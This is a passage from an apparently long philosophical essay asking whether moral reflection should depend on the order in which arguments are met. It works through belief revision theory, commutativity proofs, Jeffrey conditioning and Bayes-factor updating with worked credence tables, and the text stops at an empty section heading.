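# Should moral reflection depend on the order in which arguments are met? Order independence in belief revision and its price

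## Updating, reflection and the order of arguments

Value reflection is the process by which a person, or a procedure acting on a person's behalf, revises moral views and values in response to inputs (observations, arguments, intuitions about cases, experiences). Two people who meet the same inputs in different orders may end up with different values. Order independence is the demand that the conclusions of reflection as a whole not depend on the order of inputs. Philosophers and computer scientists study the general problem in the theory of belief change, and for many rules for changing one's mind they have worked out exactly when the order matters.

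A small example shows the difficulty. An argument persuades someone that strangers have as strong a claim on us as our family does (p). A second argument persuades her that we owe our family more (q). She sees no conflict, perhaps because she thinks that what we owe people depends on gratitude as well as on their claims. Then a third argument convinces her that p and q cannot both be true (r). She must now give up p or q, or both. Which should she give up, and should the answer be different if she had heard the argument for q first?

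Whether reflection depends on the order of arguments matters a great deal for some theories. Some accounts of well-being define what is good for a person as whatever that person would value after ideal reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a powerful AI should pursue, takes a similar approach to the wishes of humanity. On such views, reflection determines the answer rather than discovering it. If one order leads to p and another to q, the theory gives two answers and no way to choose between them. The problem is milder for people who believe in independent moral truths. They can say that at most one of two conflicting conclusions is right, though sensitivity to order still suggests that reflection is unreliable.

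### Credences and strict conditioning

Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, contrasts two ways of describing a believer. In the first, she believes a proposition, disbelieves it or suspends judgment. In the second, she has a credence in it, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. If her credence in the proposition is 0.7, for example, her credence in its negation is 0.3.

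Both descriptions use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. With only p and q at issue, there are four: both true, only p true, only q true, and neither true. An agent's credences divide a total of 1 among the worlds, and Delgrande et al. (2025) interpret each world's share as her degree of belief that it is the actual one. Her credence in p is then the sum of the shares of the two worlds where p holds. Until she learns r, she considers the world where p and q both hold possible, even if a better reasoner would have ruled it out at the start.

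Strict conditioning is the standard rule for learning something for certain. On learning A, her new credence in any proposition H becomes her old credence in H conditional on A:

P(H | A) = P(H and A) / P(A)

She deletes the worlds where A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1 again. If the four worlds start at 1/4 each and she learns r, the "both" world drops to 0 and the other three rise to 1/3 each.

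A persuasive argument for p does not make p certain. If such arguments made their conclusions certain, conditioning on p and then on q would put all her credence on the "both" world. Then r would have probability 0, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. She learns for certain only that there is a persuasive argument for p (A) and a persuasive argument for q (B). Suppose that such an argument is twice as likely to turn up for p if p is true as if it is false, and three times as likely to turn up for q if q is true as if it is false. Suppose also that A and B are independent within each world. Her credences then change as follows.

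| She has learned | Both | Only p | Only q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A, then B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| B | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| B, then A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Either of these orders, then r | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

She ends with more credence in q than in p, because the argument for q was the stronger evidence. Which argument came first has no effect, and this does not depend on the numbers. Write P_A for her credences after she learns A. If she then learns B, her credence in H becomes

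P_A(H | B) = P_A(H and B) / P_A(B)
= P(H and A and B) / P(A and B) = P(H | A and B).

The factor P(A) cancels in the second line. Starting with B leads to the same expression, since "A and B" and "B and A" are the same proposition. The only condition is that "A and B" started with a credence above 0.

### Epistemic states

Unlike a bare list of beliefs, credences show how firmly a person holds each view. Huber gives an example of the problem with using only a list. Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she also thinks that forecasters never make mistakes. On Monday she learns that the forecast for both days is rain. She drops her belief about Wednesday because she holds it least firmly. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are sometimes wrong, and her list of beliefs doesn't settle which.

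Huber is discussing AGM, a theory published in 1985 and named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it. The theory orders Sophia's beliefs by how firmly she holds them, and that ordering guides her first revision. But the revision produces only a new set of beliefs, with no new ordering to guide the second. The usual repair is to require that the believer be represented in the same way after a revision as before it, so that she still has an ordering for the next one.

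This requires an epistemic state, which is a set of beliefs together with whatever guides their later revision. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) adopts Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's version, in which conditional beliefs guide revision by specifying what the agent would believe if she came to believe something else. A ranking of possible worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, represents both her beliefs and her conditional beliefs. She believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When she learns something new, she comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where the new information holds.

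Two reflectors, Ada and Ben, both rank the "both" world first, so they have identical beliefs and each accepts p and q. But Ada ranks "only p" second and Ben ranks "only q" second, so when they learn r, Ada keeps p and Ben keeps q. Someone who had heard p first would end up in Ada's position under a rule that favored the older argument, and in Ben's under a rule that favored the newer one.

This pattern is familiar in the technical literature. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* uses it to object to AGM. If revision acts on belief sets alone, an agent who has the same beliefs in two different situations must still have the same beliefs in both after learning "not p or not q". The proposed remedy is for revision to map epistemic states to epistemic states. *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates* describes an agent with no beliefs who accepts one proposition, then a second,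 then the claim that at least one of them is false. It concludes that the same information can call for different changes to the same beliefs.

That second paper makes the claim only for belief *update*, which tracks a changing world. It leaves open whether the claim holds for *revision*, which corrects beliefs about a world that has not changed. If the light was on at noon and off at one, the order of the two reports is itself information about the light. But whether strangers' claims equal those of our family presumably does not change between one argument and the next, so someone who thinks she is finding out a fixed moral truth cannot justify order dependence in this way.

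### Commutativity

An updating rule takes an epistemic state s and an input a and returns a new epistemic state, written s ∘ a. Two inputs a and b commute in the state s when

(s ∘ a) ∘ b = (s ∘ b) ∘ a.

An updating rule is commutative if, from every starting state, every reordering of any finite sequence of inputs leads to the same final state. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner states a corresponding norm that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not influence what it is reasonable for her to believe based on that evidence. One can accept the mathematical definition and still reject the norm.

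Gardiner argues that conciliatory views of disagreement, as philosophers usually understand them, violate the norm. On these views, a person should move her opinion towards that of an equally competent person who disagrees. Simple averaging shows how the violation can happen. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in p and moves halfway towards the credence of each person she meets. If she meets someone at 0.4 and then someone at 0.2, she goes to 0.6 and then to 0.4. In the other order she goes to 0.5 and then to 0.45, because the last person she meets has the most influence.

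Checking every reordering of a long sequence would be hopeless, since ten inputs already have more than three and a half million orders. Fortunately it is enough to check pairs. If every pair of inputs commutes in every epistemic state, then the rule is commutative. The proof has two steps:

1. Swap two neighboring inputs somewhere in a sequence. The inputs before them are unchanged, so they lead to the same state t as before. The two neighbors commute in t, so the state after both of them is the same too. The remaining inputs then act on the same state in the same order, and the final state cannot differ.
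2. Any reordering of a finite sequence is a series of such swaps. To turn p, q, r into r, q, p, for example, go through q, p, r and then q, r, p. No single swap changes the final state, so the whole series does not change it either.

Two inputs must commute in every epistemic state, not just the one from which reflection starts, because swaps can happen in the middle of a sequence, after earlier inputs may have changed the state.

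### The same beliefs, the same state and the same destination

The proof also needs the two orders to produce the same epistemic state, not just the same beliefs. Suppose hearing p and then q leads to Ada's ranking, and hearing q and then p leads to Ben's. Ada and Ben hold the same beliefs after these two arguments, but their rankings differ, so their beliefs diverge when they hear r. A test of moral reflection that compared only beliefs and stopped after the second argument would miss this effect of order.

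In *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators*, Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2026) call two states strongly equivalent under a rule when every later sequence of inputs, including the empty one, yields the same beliefs from both. The neighbor-swap proof works with strong equivalence in place of strict identity, because two strongly equivalent states remain so after any further input. Strongly equivalent states can still differ internally. For example, some models attach a whole number to each world instead of just ranking the worlds, and Schwind and colleagues describe a rule for which these numbers never matter beyond the ranking they induce. Under that rule, two states with different numbers but the same ranking always yield the same beliefs. For plain rankings, however, they show that under a broad class of rules that can start from any ranking, any two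 different rankings lead to different beliefs after some sequence of inputs, so only identical rankings are strongly equivalent.

Long-run convergence is a weaker condition still. The averager ended at 0.4 in one order and 0.45 in the other. If she then meets ten more people, each with a credence of 0.3, every meeting halves the gap between those two results, and by the end it is less than 0.0001. The order of her first two conversations then makes almost no difference, even though her rule is not commutative.

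In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) draws the corresponding distinction for historical processes in general. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in a given period depends on past outcomes or on the time period, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. In Page's example, early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat at a given moment depended on who had held it before, but over time each eligible man held it about equally often. A theory concerned only with the end point of ideal reflection could allow order effects that disappear in the long run. This is less reassuring for anyone who has to act on her values next week or stop reflecting early.

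### Order and selection

A process is path dependent when its end point depends on the route taken. Routes can differ in the order of their inputs or in the inputs themselves. Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events matters and uses "phat dependence" (the letters of "path" out of order) for those in which it matters which events occurred but not in what order.

In the Polya process, an urn model, earlier draws matter a great deal but their order does not. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same color. After two maroon draws and one brown, in any order, the urn holds three maroon balls and two brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is 3/5. An early run of maroon tends to raise the share of maroon permanently. According to Page, scholars often mistakenly treat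 this process as the standard case of path dependence.

Moral reflection can behave like the urn even when the person reflecting updates flawlessly. In the table above, a person who has met only the argument for p has a credence of 2/3 in p and 1/2 in q. A person who has met only the argument for q has a credence of 1/2 in p and 3/4 in q. Both started with the same credences and updated by strict conditioning, which commutes, but they disagree about which claim is more likely. Commutativity guarantees only that they will agree once each has learned what the other knows.

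In practice, the order in which a person hears arguments also affects which ones she looks for next. Someone who has just been convinced by the argument for p may spend the following year reading about global poverty and never come across the argument for q. Had she heard the argument for q first, she might have read about the ethics of friendship instead. The early order has made a lasting difference to her values, and a commutative rule cannot prevent this, because it only guarantees the same result when the same arguments are reordered, and the two reading lists contain different arguments. To remove this kind of path dependence, one would have to control which arguments she meets, for instance by requiring that she eventually meet them all.

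## The argument that order should not matter

Unlike serial averaging, strict conditioning gives the same result in every order. This difference counts against averaging only if there is reason to think that a person's conclusions should not depend on the order in which she met her inputs.

Examples make order independence attractive. A detective finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and then hears testimony that gives her an alibi. He should end up suspicious of the maid but not convinced of her guilt, whichever he learns first. *Iterated revision as prioritized merging* (Delgrande, Dubois and Lang, 2006) describes someone who comes home to answering machine messages from three friends, each reporting independently on a party she missed. The order of the messages should not affect what she believes about the party.

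In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly imagines a dogmatist who gets conflicting testimony from two equally reliable authorities. Once the dogmatist has an opinion, he dismisses all contrary evidence as misleading, so he believes whichever authority he consulted first, perhaps the one whose office was closer to his home. If he understands his own habits, he knows that he would hold the opposite view if he had visited the offices in the other order. Kelly rejects dogmatism by appealing to the same norm that Gardiner uses against averaging.

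Behind these examples is an argument with four premises:

1. The reflector receives the same total input in both orders.
2. The order itself carries no information about the question.
3. What she is reflecting on does not change while she reflects.
4. She can take in each input fully whenever it comes.

So she should reach the same conclusion in both orders.

If all four premises are true, the two orders don't differ in anything that bears on the question, so any difference in her conclusions would have to come from something irrelevant. This step assumes that her starting point and her total input together settle what she should conclude. Gardiner connects the issue to the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence makes at most one level of confidence in a proposition rational. Anyone who grants that the evidence is the same in both orders but still recommends different credences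 has to deny that thesis. The four-premise argument relies on a weaker assumption, which allows that two people with different starting credences might reasonably disagree about the same evidence, as long as neither person's answer depends on the order.

### Recent information in a static world

In many formal theories of belief revision, order matters by design. These theories adopt the success postulate, which requires the reasoner to believe the newest input after every revision, and they have her revise each time an input arrives. As Delgrande and colleagues point out, these assumptions together give newer inputs priority over older ones. A reasoner who receives both "p" and "not p" ends up believing whichever came last.

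Favoring recent information is sensible when the world is changing, as with the light that was on at noon and off at one. But the party is over, and the three messages about it could have arrived in any order. Delgrande and colleagues conclude that a static world gives no general reason to favor recent information. Sometimes the older source deserves more weight, as when a historian trusts the earliest account of an ancient event because its author lived closest to it. A newer source is sometimes more reliable, but then its reliability justifies the extra weight. Delgrande and colleagues propose prioritized merging, which ranks inputs by reliability instead of by date.

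In the three-argument example, if the reflector follows a rule that favors the newer argument, her view of what we owe strangers depends on which of two talks she attended later, even though the dates of the talks don't affect a fixed moral fact.

She might reply that she has become a better judge with age, so the arguments she accepted recently deserve more trust. That is a reason to reassess the earlier argument with her improved judgment, not to discount it for being old.

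### When the order is evidence

The second premise is false in some ordinary cases. A lecturer may save his weakest argument for last, when the audience is tired. A teacher may arrange lessons by difficulty, so that later lessons correct simplifications in earlier ones. A student who hears a simple rule in the first week and an exception to it in the tenth should probably accept the exception.

Suppose a speaker gives one argument for p and one for q. A listener cannot tell which is stronger, and has a credence of 1/2 that it is the argument for p. She knows that the speaker puts the stronger argument first 80% of the time, whichever it is. If the argument for p comes first, her credence that it is the stronger one becomes

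(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If it comes second, her credence becomes 0.2. She hears the same two arguments in both cases, but she is right to draw different conclusions.

The natural repair is to count the order as a further input. The listener has then learned three things: the argument for p, the argument for q, and which of them the speaker put first. She can learn these in any order. Suppose she drops the pages of a transcript and reads the argument for q first, but the page numbers show that the speaker began with p. Her credence that the argument for p is stronger should be 0.8, just as if she had been in the room, because only the speaker's order is evidence of which argument is stronger.

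This repair makes the requirement weaker. If order always counted as part of the input, no two orders would ever contain the same total input, and the argument would never apply to anything. So the order should count only where it bears on the question. Write A and B for the two arguments, O₁ and O₂ for the two orders, and H for the claim at issue. The order makes no difference to H when

P(H | A and B and O₁) = P(H | A and B and O₂).

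If this equation holds, the reflector should reach the same conclusion about H in either order. Otherwise, she may let the order influence her, but only because of what she has reason to think the order indicates.

The weaker requirement still rules out a lot. Someone who defends an order effect in this way has to explain what the order is evidence of. She should also be willing to draw the same conclusion if she hears about the order from someone else. Kelly's dogmatist fails this test because the distance from his home to an authority's office is not evidence about who is right.

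One could try to excuse more order effects by counting the reflector's own credences as evidence. Two people who met the same inputs in different orders would then have different evidence, because they held different credences along the way. Gardiner objects that this would let people create evidence from nothing. Someone who came to believe at random that the local cinema is showing a certain film would have evidence for that belief just by holding it.

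### Unequal attention

The first and fourth premises are harder to satisfy than they look. Kelly discusses a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which people with opposing views on whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies. Their views moved further apart. They had examined the studies they disliked more closely than the others, and many of the flaws they found were real.

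Kelly describes how this can make the order matter. Suppose someone learns that a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighboring state without it, and concludes that the death penalty deters murder. When she later meets evidence against deterrence, she looks for another explanation of that evidence and may find a good one. If she had met the evidence against deterrence first, she would have looked for another explanation of the lower murder rate instead. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person has thought of, so the two orders can leave her with different levels of confidence, both reasonable.

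Kelly thinks the norm still holds despite this, because "evidence" has two senses. In the narrow sense it means data, and the data are the same in both orders. In the broad sense it includes everything a person is aware of that affects what she is justified in believing, such as the alternative explanations she knows about. The order of the data affects which broad evidence she ends up with, but given that evidence, the order makes no further difference to what she should believe.

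The same thing can happen with moral arguments. A person who already accepts p may check the argument for q line by line and find an equivocation that she would have missed without an opinion. Someone who hears the argument for q first may never notice the problem. They have heard the same arguments, but only one of them knows about the flaw. An ideal reasoner would find every flaw regardless of what she already believed, so the fourth premise would be true of her. Other people have limited time, and Kelly treats how much attention to give an argument as a practical question, whose answer can depend on whether the person has a plane to catch.

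He does ask people who know how this works to correct for it. A person who is unaware of it can reasonably believe what her total evidence supports. Once she learns about it, she knows that her evidence is probably skewed toward what she believed first, and she should become less confident in those beliefs. This reduces the advantage of the argument she met first, though she will rarely know exactly how much to correct.

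Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the norm against order effects is ambiguous. It might apply to people's judgments partway through a series of cases, or only to their judgments after they have met every case. On the first reading the norm is false, since people who are partway through have met different cases. On the second, they argue, it would count against the reliability of deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, because all of these are sensitive to order in the relevant way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an order effect makes moral intuition worthless. But the four-premise argument leads only to the more modest conclusion that something has gone wrong in a particular case. A witness whose story depends on the order of the lawyer's questions has made a mistake somewhere, even if her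 memory is generally good.

### Discovering values and making them

Whether the third premise is true of moral reflection depends on what morality is. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, so reflecting on them doesn't change them and the premise holds. It holds even though our obligations vary with our circumstances, such as how rich we are. Delgrande and colleagues note, following *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, that the world may change as long as the propositions about it do not. "The light was on at noon" stays true after someone turns the light off. In the same way, a claim about what a person with a certain income owed strangers in a certain year does not become false when her income changes.

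Other people think that each person discovers her values in herself. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay that argues against moral realism, considers the view that a person's idealized values are "here for me to discover". These are the values she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. This looks like moral realism on a personal scale, with a fixed fact for her to find. But the essay adds that the fact must be unique, so different runs of her reflection must not lead to vastly different values.

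The order of arguments can differ between runs of reflection, so someone who holds this view cannot just assume a fixed fact and infer that order should not matter. If ideal reflection would lead her to p in one order and to q in the other, there was nothing definite for her to discover on that point. The essay calls such values under-defined. When two actual runs disagree, however, she may just have reasoned badly in one of them.

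A third possibility is that reflection partly makes a person's values, because when she commits herself to a principle it becomes part of who she is. The essay mentions a model in which her attachment to her principles grows whenever her views reach a stable balance. Someone who hears the argument for p and commits herself to p before hearing the argument for q is in a different position from someone who heard them the other way round. The third premise then fails even if dates are added. Reports about a light do not affect the light, but here hearing an argument can change the values in question, as if each report flipped the switch. "On Friday she values p" may be true if she heard the arguments in one order and false if she heard them in the other. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) explains why it is hard to see how anyone can make her own values. New values that follow from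 her old ones seem to involve no real change, while new values that conflict with them seem not to be her own doing.

Even on this third view, the argument applies to part of moral reflection. The essay takes a middle position, that much of what people learn about their moral options is discovery. Whether p and q can both be true is a matter of logic, and how much a donation helps a stranger is a matter of fact. A person's commitments change neither, so she should want her views about them not to depend on order. Realists and their opponents disagree about how much of morality is like this. The four-premise argument can't settle their disagreement, because accepting its third premise already means taking a side.

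### Irrational or just arbitrary?

Suppose a woman believes that strangers have as strong a claim on us as our family does, and traces this belief to a lecture she went into because it was raining. She checks every step of her reasoning since then and finds no mistake. If the weather had been dry, she would have heard the opposing argument first and reached the opposite view by equally good steps. She may accept that both paths were rational and still object that her view is arbitrary, since nothing about morality explains why she holds it rather than the other one.

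Kelly doubts that a person's belief is unreasonable just because she could easily have had different evidence, as long as the belief fits her total evidence. This is a reply to the charge of irrationality, and the woman in the lecture hall could accept it and still feel no better.

Her complaint can also arise when the total input is the same in both orders. Suppose the uniqueness thesis is false and her evidence permits her to accept either p or q, regardless of which argument she met first. The order then has no effect on what it is reasonable for her to believe, but it may still determine which of the two she believes. If it does, she satisfies Kelly's norm, which concerns what is reasonable, but violates order independence, which concerns the conclusions she reaches.

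In a dialogue near the end of *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, a critic asks why anyone who rejects moral realism would form definite views on contested moral questions, given that the choice seems arbitrary. The reply compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter have different ideas of fitness, and each can train for their own while knowing that the other is just as defensible. This is a fair answer for someone who has seen the options and embraced one, but it is less helpful to someone who never knew that the order of two lectures had decided her view. The choice between p and q also affects how much help strangers get, whereas a runner's choice mostly affects her own body.

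The complaint about arbitrariness applies to far more than order. Where a person grew up affects her starting credences and the arguments she meets, and strict conditioning carries these influences into her conclusions even though it is commutative. Someone who wants order independence because she dislikes arbitrariness therefore has to explain why the order of arguments should bother her more than where she grew up. One possible practical answer is that she can go through the arguments again in a different order but can't change where she grew up.

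## Jeffrey conditioning and the Bayes-factor repair

Strict conditioning commutes, but it applies only when a person learns something for certain, and experience often leaves her uncertain. In a well-known example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a man looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, though it could be blue and might possibly be violet. His credence that it is green rises from 0.30 to 0.70, while his credence in blue falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and his credence in violet falls from 0.40 to 0.05.

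A defender of strict conditioning can reply that the observer learned for certain how the cloth looked. But before lighting the candle, he would have needed credences about whether the cloth would look exactly like this if it were green, blue or violet in order to condition on that. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, make the same point about a voice on the radio. A listener knows that either Olivier or Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare, and when she hears the voice, she thinks it is probably Olivier's. She recognizes it directly, and they call the demand for a list of vocal features to condition on "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

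Moral intuitions are often like the voice. Suppose a woman imagines a father who can save either his daughter or a stranger's child from a fire, and it seems to her that he ought to save his daughter. This raises her credence that we owe our family more (q), but she keeps some doubt because she knows such intuitions may be mere partiality. The earlier calculation for the three-argument example required prior credences about how likely a persuasive argument for q was to turn up if q was true and if it was false. She probably had no such credences about this intuition. Jeffrey's rule lets her start from the change in her credence in q and work out how her other credences should change.

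### Jeffrey's formula

The rule needs a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "green", "blue" and "violet". The propositions are the cells of the partition. Call them E₁ to Eₙ, and write P for the old credences and P′ for the new ones. The experience gives each cell a new credence, and these add up to 1. Jeffrey conditioning then gives every other proposition H the credence

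P′(H) = P(H | E₁) × P′(E₁) + … + P(H | Eₙ) × P′(Eₙ).

Suppose the man sells cloth and thinks this piece has a 0.4 chance of selling tomorrow if it is green or blue, and a 0.8 chance if it is violet. Before he lit the candle, his credence that it would sell was 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.56. Afterwards it was 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.42.

The formula depends on an assumption called rigidity, which is that credences conditional on the cells stay fixed:

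P′(H | Eᵢ) = P(H | Eᵢ) for every H and every cell Eᵢ whose new credence is above 0.

The candlelight changed his credence that the cloth is violet, but not his credence that it will sell if it is violet. The laws of probability require P′(H) to be the sum of the terms P′(H | Eᵢ) × P′(Eᵢ), and because of rigidity he can use his old conditional credences in that sum. Strict conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets a credence of 1.

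*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2025) gives a sufficient condition for accepting rigidity, which is that the experience bears on other matters only through its bearing on the cells. Jeffrey conditioning then gives the same answer as strict conditioning on a full description of the experience, for anyone who has the credences that strict conditioning requires. The woman's intuition about the fire meets this condition if it affects her other moral views only by making q more likely. If it also makes her wonder whether she can trust her intuitions at all, rigidity may fail, as it does in many cases where new evidence undermines old evidence. Diaconis and Zabell emphasize that she has to judge at every step whether rigidity holds, and that mathematics can't settle the question.

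*Updating Probabilities* (2014) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares Jeffrey conditioning with strict conditioning on a larger set of possibilities, which covers both what a person might observe and how the world might be. The two methods agree only under stringent conditions, though these can be realistic when all the observations concern the same partition.

The choice of partition matters too. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) points out that if each cell contains a single world, and every world started with some credence, then any change of credence counts as Jeffrey conditioning. Rigidity has nothing to hold fixed inside such a cell. So the rule constrains a reflector only if she can say which broader question her input was about.

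### Two failures of commutativity

Jeffrey conditioning does not commute if each input sets a proposition's credence to a given value. In the simplest case, both inputs concern the same proposition A. Setting its credence to 0.8 and then to 0.6 leaves it at 0.6, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.8, because the second input overrides the first.

The order can also matter when the inputs concern different propositions. Let A be the proposition that animals have moral claims on us, and B the proposition that future people do. Someone thinks A and B are probably either both true or both false. She starts with a credence of 0.4 that both are true, 0.1 that only A is, 0.1 that only B is, and 0.4 that neither is. One input sets her credence in A to 0.8, and the other sets her credence in B to 0.3.

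| Step | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Credence in A | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set A to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Then set B to 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set B to 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Then set A to 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

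The first step raises A from 0.5 to 0.8, multiplying the probability of each world where A is true by 1.6 and of each world where A is false by 0.4. Because A and B are correlated, this also raises B to 0.68. The second input then lowers B to 0.30, which lowers A to 0.63. In the other order, A ends at 0.80 and B at about 0.52. In both cases, the last input sets the final probability of its own proposition and partly undoes the effect of the earlier input.

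### When Jeffrey updates commute without repair

Some pairs of Jeffrey updates do commute. Diaconis and Zabell imagine a criminal case with four defendants, a, b, c and d, and a credence of 1/4 that each is the thief. Evidence that the thief was probably left-handed sets the credence in "a or b", the left-handed defendants, to 0.8. Evidence that the thief was probably a woman sets the credence in "a or c", the female defendants, to 0.7. Whichever update comes first, the final credences are 0.56 for a, 0.24 for b, 0.14 for c and 0.06 for d.

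The order has no effect here because the evidence about handedness leaves the credence that the thief is a woman at 1/2, and the evidence about sex leaves the credence that the thief is left-handed at 1/2. Diaconis and Zabell call this condition, in which updating on either partition leaves the credences on the other unchanged, Jeffrey independence. They prove that two Jeffrey updates commute exactly when it holds.

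For two yes-or-no questions, Jeffrey independence is the same as ordinary probabilistic independence, except in the trivial case where neither input changes anything. With three or more cells on each side, updates on two correlated partitions can still commute for some particular new credences, but they commute for all new credences only if the partitions are independent to begin with. This doesn't help moral reflection much, because views about one question usually bear on others. In the three-argument example, p and q start out independent but stop being so once she learns that they can't both be true.

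Diaconis and Zabell nevertheless conclude that noncommutativity is "not a real problem". They have in mind someone who has settled on new credences for both partitions and wants to work out the rest of her opinions. An acceptable sequence of updates must end with both of those credences in place. They show that if both orders meet this condition, they agree about everything else too. In the table above, neither order ends with A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, so neither correctly describes someone who holds both credences.

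This answer works for a person who already knows where she stands on both questions, but someone who is still reflecting has a series of inputs and wants to find out where they lead.

There are also cases where both credences end up as instructed in one order but not in the other. In the table, setting A to 0.8 brings B to 0.68, so if the next input is "set B to 0.68", nothing changes. In the reverse order, setting B to 0.68 raises it from 0.50, and setting A to 0.8 then raises it again to about 0.79. The same instruction about B did nothing in one order and raised her credence in the other, so it is hard to believe that she got the same evidence about B in both cases.

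### Bayes factors

Rudolf Carnap had already identified the source of the trouble in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A person's credence after an experience reflects all her evidence, including what she knew before, so "set B to 0.3" describes the combined result of the new input and her earlier opinion. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* likewise argues that an experience can't fix the same new credence for everyone who has it, because the new credence should depend on the old one.

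In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed describing each input by how strongly it supports a proposition instead. The mathematician Carl Wagner later developed the idea. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, describes inputs by their Bayes factors and drops Field's assumption that the numbers measure the effect of a physical stimulus on the senses. ("Probability kinematics" is another name for Jeffrey conditioning.) The odds on A are the credence in A divided by the credence in not-A, and the Bayes factor for A is the new odds divided by the old odds:

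β = [P′(A) / P′(not-A)] / [P(A) / P(not-A)].

A factor of 1 leaves the credence in A unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest thinking of β as the odds the experience would produce in someone with no prior opinion either way. A factor of 4 raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.8, one of 0.2 to 0.5, and one of 0.8 to about 0.94.

If someone learns a proposition by strict conditioning, the Bayes factor for A is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if A is true divided by how probable it is if A is false. The first calculation for the three-argument example therefore already used Bayes factors, of 2 for p and 3 for q. When a partition has more than two cells, each cell gets a factor relative to one chosen cell. For the candlelit cloth, the factor is 2.8 for green against blue and 0.15 for violet against blue.

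The proof that inputs of this kind commute takes four steps:

1. To apply a factor β for A, multiply the credence of each world where A is true by β, leave the other worlds alone, and then divide every world's credence by the new total so that they sum to 1.
2. This is a Jeffrey update. The worlds where A is true keep their proportions to each other, and so do the worlds where A is false, which means that rigidity holds. The odds on A are β times what they were.
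3. Now apply β for A and then γ for B. Let a(w) be β if A is true in world w and 1 otherwise, and let b(w) be γ if B is true in w and 1 otherwise. After both updates the credence of w is P(w) × a(w) × b(w), divided by the sum of the same product over all worlds. The division after the first update has canceled out, because it affected every world equally.
4. In the other order the product is P(w) × b(w) × a(w), which is the same number.

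This holds for any starting credences, so by the argument about swapping neighbors, Bayes-factor inputs commute in sequences of any length. The two orders produce the same credence in every world, not just in A and B, so the credences will still match after any later input. Learning something for certain also commutes with these inputs, since it multiplies the credence in each world it rules out by 0. The only requirement is that the inputs together leave at least one world with nonzero credence.

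*Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) recommends storing evidence as a multiset, which records how many times each item occurs but not when. A set is not enough because it does not record repetitions. Two separate arguments with a factor of 2 each have a combined factor of 4, but a reflector who listed "argument with a factor of 2" only once would be left with a factor of 2.

### The second example again

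When the update on A came first, it raised the odds on A from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. The update on B then lowered the odds on B from about 2.13 (0.68/0.32) to about 0.43 (0.30/0.70), a factor of about 0.20. Applying the same factors in the opposite order gives the following.

| Step | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Credence in A | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
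| Factor of 0.20 for B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Then factor of 4 for A | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The last row is the same as when A went first. The input about B now lowers B to 0.17 instead of 0.30, because the same factor applies to a starting credence of 0.50 instead of 0.68. The input about A then raises B through the correlation.

In the original reverse order, the factors were about 0.43 for B and 6.5 for A. That person had weaker evidence against B and stronger evidence for A, so the inputs themselves differed, not only their order. Wagner accepts that identical learning in a different order should lead to the same final credences, but he rejects the further assumption that learning is identical whenever it produces the same credences. The proof does not show whether identical learning consists in equal Bayes factors.

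### Jeffrey's mistake about ratios

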